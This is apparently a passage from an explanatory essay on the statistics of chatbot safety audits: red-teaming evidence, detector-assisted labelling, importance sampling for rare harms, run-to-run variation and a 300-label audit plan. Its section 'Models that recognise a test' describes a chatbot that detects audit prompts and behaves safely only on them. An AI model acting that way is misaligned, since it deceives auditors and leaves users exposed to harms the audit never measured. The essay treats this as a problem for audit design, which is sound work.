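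Red-teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model fail, can gather evidence faster. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favours "acceptable" by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the failure rates being compared are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a campaign informative, though. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would favour "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1.

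These success rates are illustrative. To measure the first one, the auditor needs reference models known to have the fault. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the previous answers. The result concerns whether a determined tester can make the model fail, not how often ordinary users will see a failure.

### Which savings survive

E and F are chatbots, so nobody knows which of their answers are harmful until someone has graded them. If they were two-class filters with these error rates, the auditor could see where they disagreed and label only those messages, which would take about 21 labels instead of 1,610.

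A detector, such as an automated judge, can screen the answers before the expert grades any. Suppose it flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. On 10,000 prompts, it flags about 189 of E's answers, of which 90 are harmful, and about 145 of F's, of which 45 are harmful. The expert grades 25 random flagged answers from each chatbot, and the auditor multiplies the share found harmful by that chatbot's flag rate. The auditor then picks F about 96 percent of the time, using 50 expert judgments instead of 3,220.

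The saving depends on the detector catching the same share of both chatbots' harmful answers. If it caught 90 percent of F's but only 40 percent of E's, perhaps because E's are subtler, the confirmed rates would be 0.45 percent for F and 0.40 percent for E. E would look safer even if the expert graded every flagged answer.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models grade the same 35,005 answers to harmful requests. One judged that 2,915 of the answers complied with the request, but the other classified 940 of those, almost a third, as refusals. People didn't grade the answers, so it is unclear which judge was right. An auditor who used the second judge to detect compliance would have skipped all 940.

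The auditor therefore has to grade some unflagged answers at random. In the example, E has about 10 harmful answers among 9,811 unflagged ones. Under Neyman's rule, 23 percent of the labels would go to flagged answers, and estimating E's harm rate would take about 17 percent as many labels as with plain random sampling.

That figure is misleading for a small audit. With 300 labels, about 230 would go to unflagged answers, and there is a 79 percent chance that none of those would be harmful. Finding no harm in 230 answers would only show that the harm rate among unflagged answers is below 1.3 percent, and that limit is higher than the total rate of harm the detector caught. The proxy correction for automated judges has the same weakness, because it can't correct for errors of a kind absent from the audit labels. A detector can therefore save most of the labels needed to rank models, but far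 fewer of those needed to certify a model.

### Estimating very small probabilities

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so each prompt has its own probability of a harmful answer. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers contains no harmful one 95 percent of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such probabilities by importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer back:

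estimated probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. A sample of 500 then contains about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is typically off by about 9 percent of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise. Real weights are far less even, but in tests on 313 harmful queries, Angell and colleagues still needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

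An automated judge graded the answers, so the method saves computing time rather than audit labels. It also needs access to the model's weights. As with reweighted old data, the estimate misses any kind of harmful answer that the copy never gives.

A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one query, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst rewording. To estimate the harm rate in a deployment, an auditor needs many different prompts from the target pool.

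Estimates for many prompts can also predict the worst case among new ones. If a share s of prompts has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts does is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 new prompts is 63 percent. Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rate from 30 percent of the reworded queries and accurately predicted the worst case in the rest. But they split the queries at random, so versions of the same query could end up in both parts. Deployment with different prompts would be a harder test.

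### Variation between repeated runs

Most safety tests run each prompt once. Larsen gave each of four small language models the same 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5 percent of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised agreement only to 95.1 percent, and taking the majority of ten raised it to 97.8 percent. At a fixed temperature, agreement for single runs ranged from 98.7 percent at the least random setting to 90.3 percent at the most random. Stability also varied by topic, with unstable verdicts for 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 requests about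 self-harm.

Majority verdicts can hide harm that an auditor needs to count. If a prompt draws a harmful answer in 40 percent of runs, its majority verdict is "harmless", but two in five users who send it get a harmful answer. Running each of many random prompts once gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate. Repeating prompts uses labels that could have gone to new ones. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, 300 judgments spread evenly over 30 prompts give an estimate only as precise as 158 judgments of different prompts would. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number falls to 55.

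Repeated runs are useful when an automated judge grades them, or when particular prompts matter in themselves. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts. Some models that looked alike with three runs per prompt differed by up to a factor of two with 20 to 100 runs, and the models' ranking changed. Most estimates settled after 20 to 50 runs. The longer test also included higher temperatures, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

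Reports should make clear whether they count prompts or answers. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported testing Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers each, and finding at least one harmful answer on four prompts. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Readers can't calculate the harm rate per answer, which matters more to users, because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

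### Unequal costs and small groups

If a chatbot answers a million prompts a day, a gap of half a point means it would give 5,000 more harmful answers a day with E than with F. An auditor who accepts a regret of one point for ordinary errors may need a much smaller limit for harm.

Kaur bases the required evidence on the relative harm of the two possible errors. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the safe and unsafe hypotheses are equally likely at first, a test with no failures must be at least L times as likely under the safe hypothesis as under the unsafe one. With L at 100, ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent in favour of 0.5 percent takes 915 prompts with no failures, and ruling out 0.1 percent in favour of 0.05 percent takes 9,204.

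Harms also differ in severity, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose that all of E's failures are mild and count as 1 unit of harm each, while one in ten of F's is severe and counts as 100. The average harm per 100 prompts is then 1 for E and 5.45 for F. But F's severe failures occur on only 0.05 percent of prompts, so a sample of 300 has just a 14 percent chance of containing at least one. Most small audits would therefore pick F, the more harmful chatbot. If severe failures could decide the choice, the auditor needs to look for them specifically, such as by red-teaming or using a detector built for that type of harm.

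Small groups of users pose a similar problem. If 5 percent of prompts are in Portuguese, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. If none of those 15 leads to a harmful response, we can be 95 percent confident only that the harm rate in Portuguese is below 18 percent. Certifying a harm rate below 1 percent in each of ten groups, at the same confidence level, takes 299 clean prompts per group, or 2,990 in total. For 95 percent confidence in all ten results together, each group needs 528 clean prompts.

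### Why the winner needs fresh labels

The candidate with the fewest observed failures was probably helped by luck. Suppose ten chatbots all have a harm rate of 1 percent, their failures are independent, and the auditor tests them on the same 300 prompts. The lowest measured harm rate will average about 0.24 percent, or about a quarter of the true rate.

This luck also makes certification less reliable. Each of the ten candidates has about a 5 percent chance of a clean result on 299 prompts, but the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 40 percent. With two candidates, it is nearly 10 percent. An auditor who picks the cleanest candidate and certifies it on the same labels will therefore approve an unsafe model more often than the stated 5 percent.

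The simplest remedy is to choose a model first, then certify it on random prompts that weren't used to choose it. Its score on those prompts is unbiased even if the first stage picked the wrong model. The alternative is to hold every candidate to a stricter standard. With ten candidates, each must answer 528 prompts without a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts in ordinary use, but detects that 80 percent of audit prompts are tests and never gives harmful answers to those. Its harm rate in the audit is then 0.2 percent. It would give no harmful answers on 299 audit prompts about 55 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent expected at its ordinary harm rate, and would look safer than F.

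This is a kind of concept shift. The same prompt has a different chance of producing a harmful answer in the audit than in deployment, so importance weights can't correct the difference, even if the audit prompts match the deployment prompts perfectly. A larger sample would measure the audit rate more precisely, but that rate would still differ from the rate in deployment. Similarly, Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, combining many tests can't provide more information than that strategy reveals.

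Auditing a reference model with a known fault shows how often the audit finds that fault, but this detection rate is too optimistic if the candidate recognises tests and the reference model doesn't. The most direct check is to grade answers from actual use, such as a limited trial release, and compare their harm rate with the audit's. For rare harms, this comparison takes as many labels as ranking two models, so a small audit can detect only a large difference.

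### A plan for 300 labels

Six large AI companies have pledged to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Their commitments, listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, are voluntary and set no sample size. Desai (2026), whose company sells such assessments, says in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor.

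Suppose an auditor has 300 judgments, a pool of several thousand target prompts and the detector described above, and has to choose between E and F. The auditor fixes the following plan before seeing any labels.

| Step | Judgments | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank E and F | 50 | Grade 25 random flagged answers from each and pick the chatbot with the lower confirmed harm rate |
| Certify the winner | 250 | Grade one answer to each of 250 new random prompts and certify a rate below 2 percent if at most one is harmful |

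**What to rank.** With 10,000 prompts, the first step picks F about 96 percent of the time if the detector is equally sensitive to both chatbots. The report should call this a ranking on the harms the detector can find. If the two confirmed rates are nearly equal, the auditor can choose by usefulness or price.

**What to certify.** The 250 prompts come from the target pool, and the expert grades the answers without seeing the detector's flags. A model with a true rate of 2 percent passes about 4 percent of the time, so the certificate has at least 95 percent confidence. F passes about 64 percent of the time and E about 29 percent. The winner fails at the second harmful answer, so the auditor can stop there. It may still be the safer of the two, but the audit hasn't shown that its rate is below 2 percent.

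Certifying a limit of 1 percent would take 299 of the 300 judgments, leaving almost none for the ranking, and F would pass only 22 percent of the time. The auditor can do better if the detector will also block flagged answers after deployment. Users will then see only unflagged answers, so the auditor can use all 250 judgments on those. About 0.05 percent of F's unflagged answers are harmful, so F has an 88 percent chance of a clean result. That result would certify that fewer than 1.2 percent of the answers users see are harmful.

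The 300 judgments can't show which chatbot produces fewer of the harms that the detector misses, or whether the winner is safe for each group of users. They also provide almost no information about a severe harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, because a sample of 250 prompts has only a 2.5 percent chance of including one. The report should list these questions as open and name the evidence that could answer them, such as red-teaming for severe harms and graded answers from a trial release for behaviour that changes when a chatbot is being tested.
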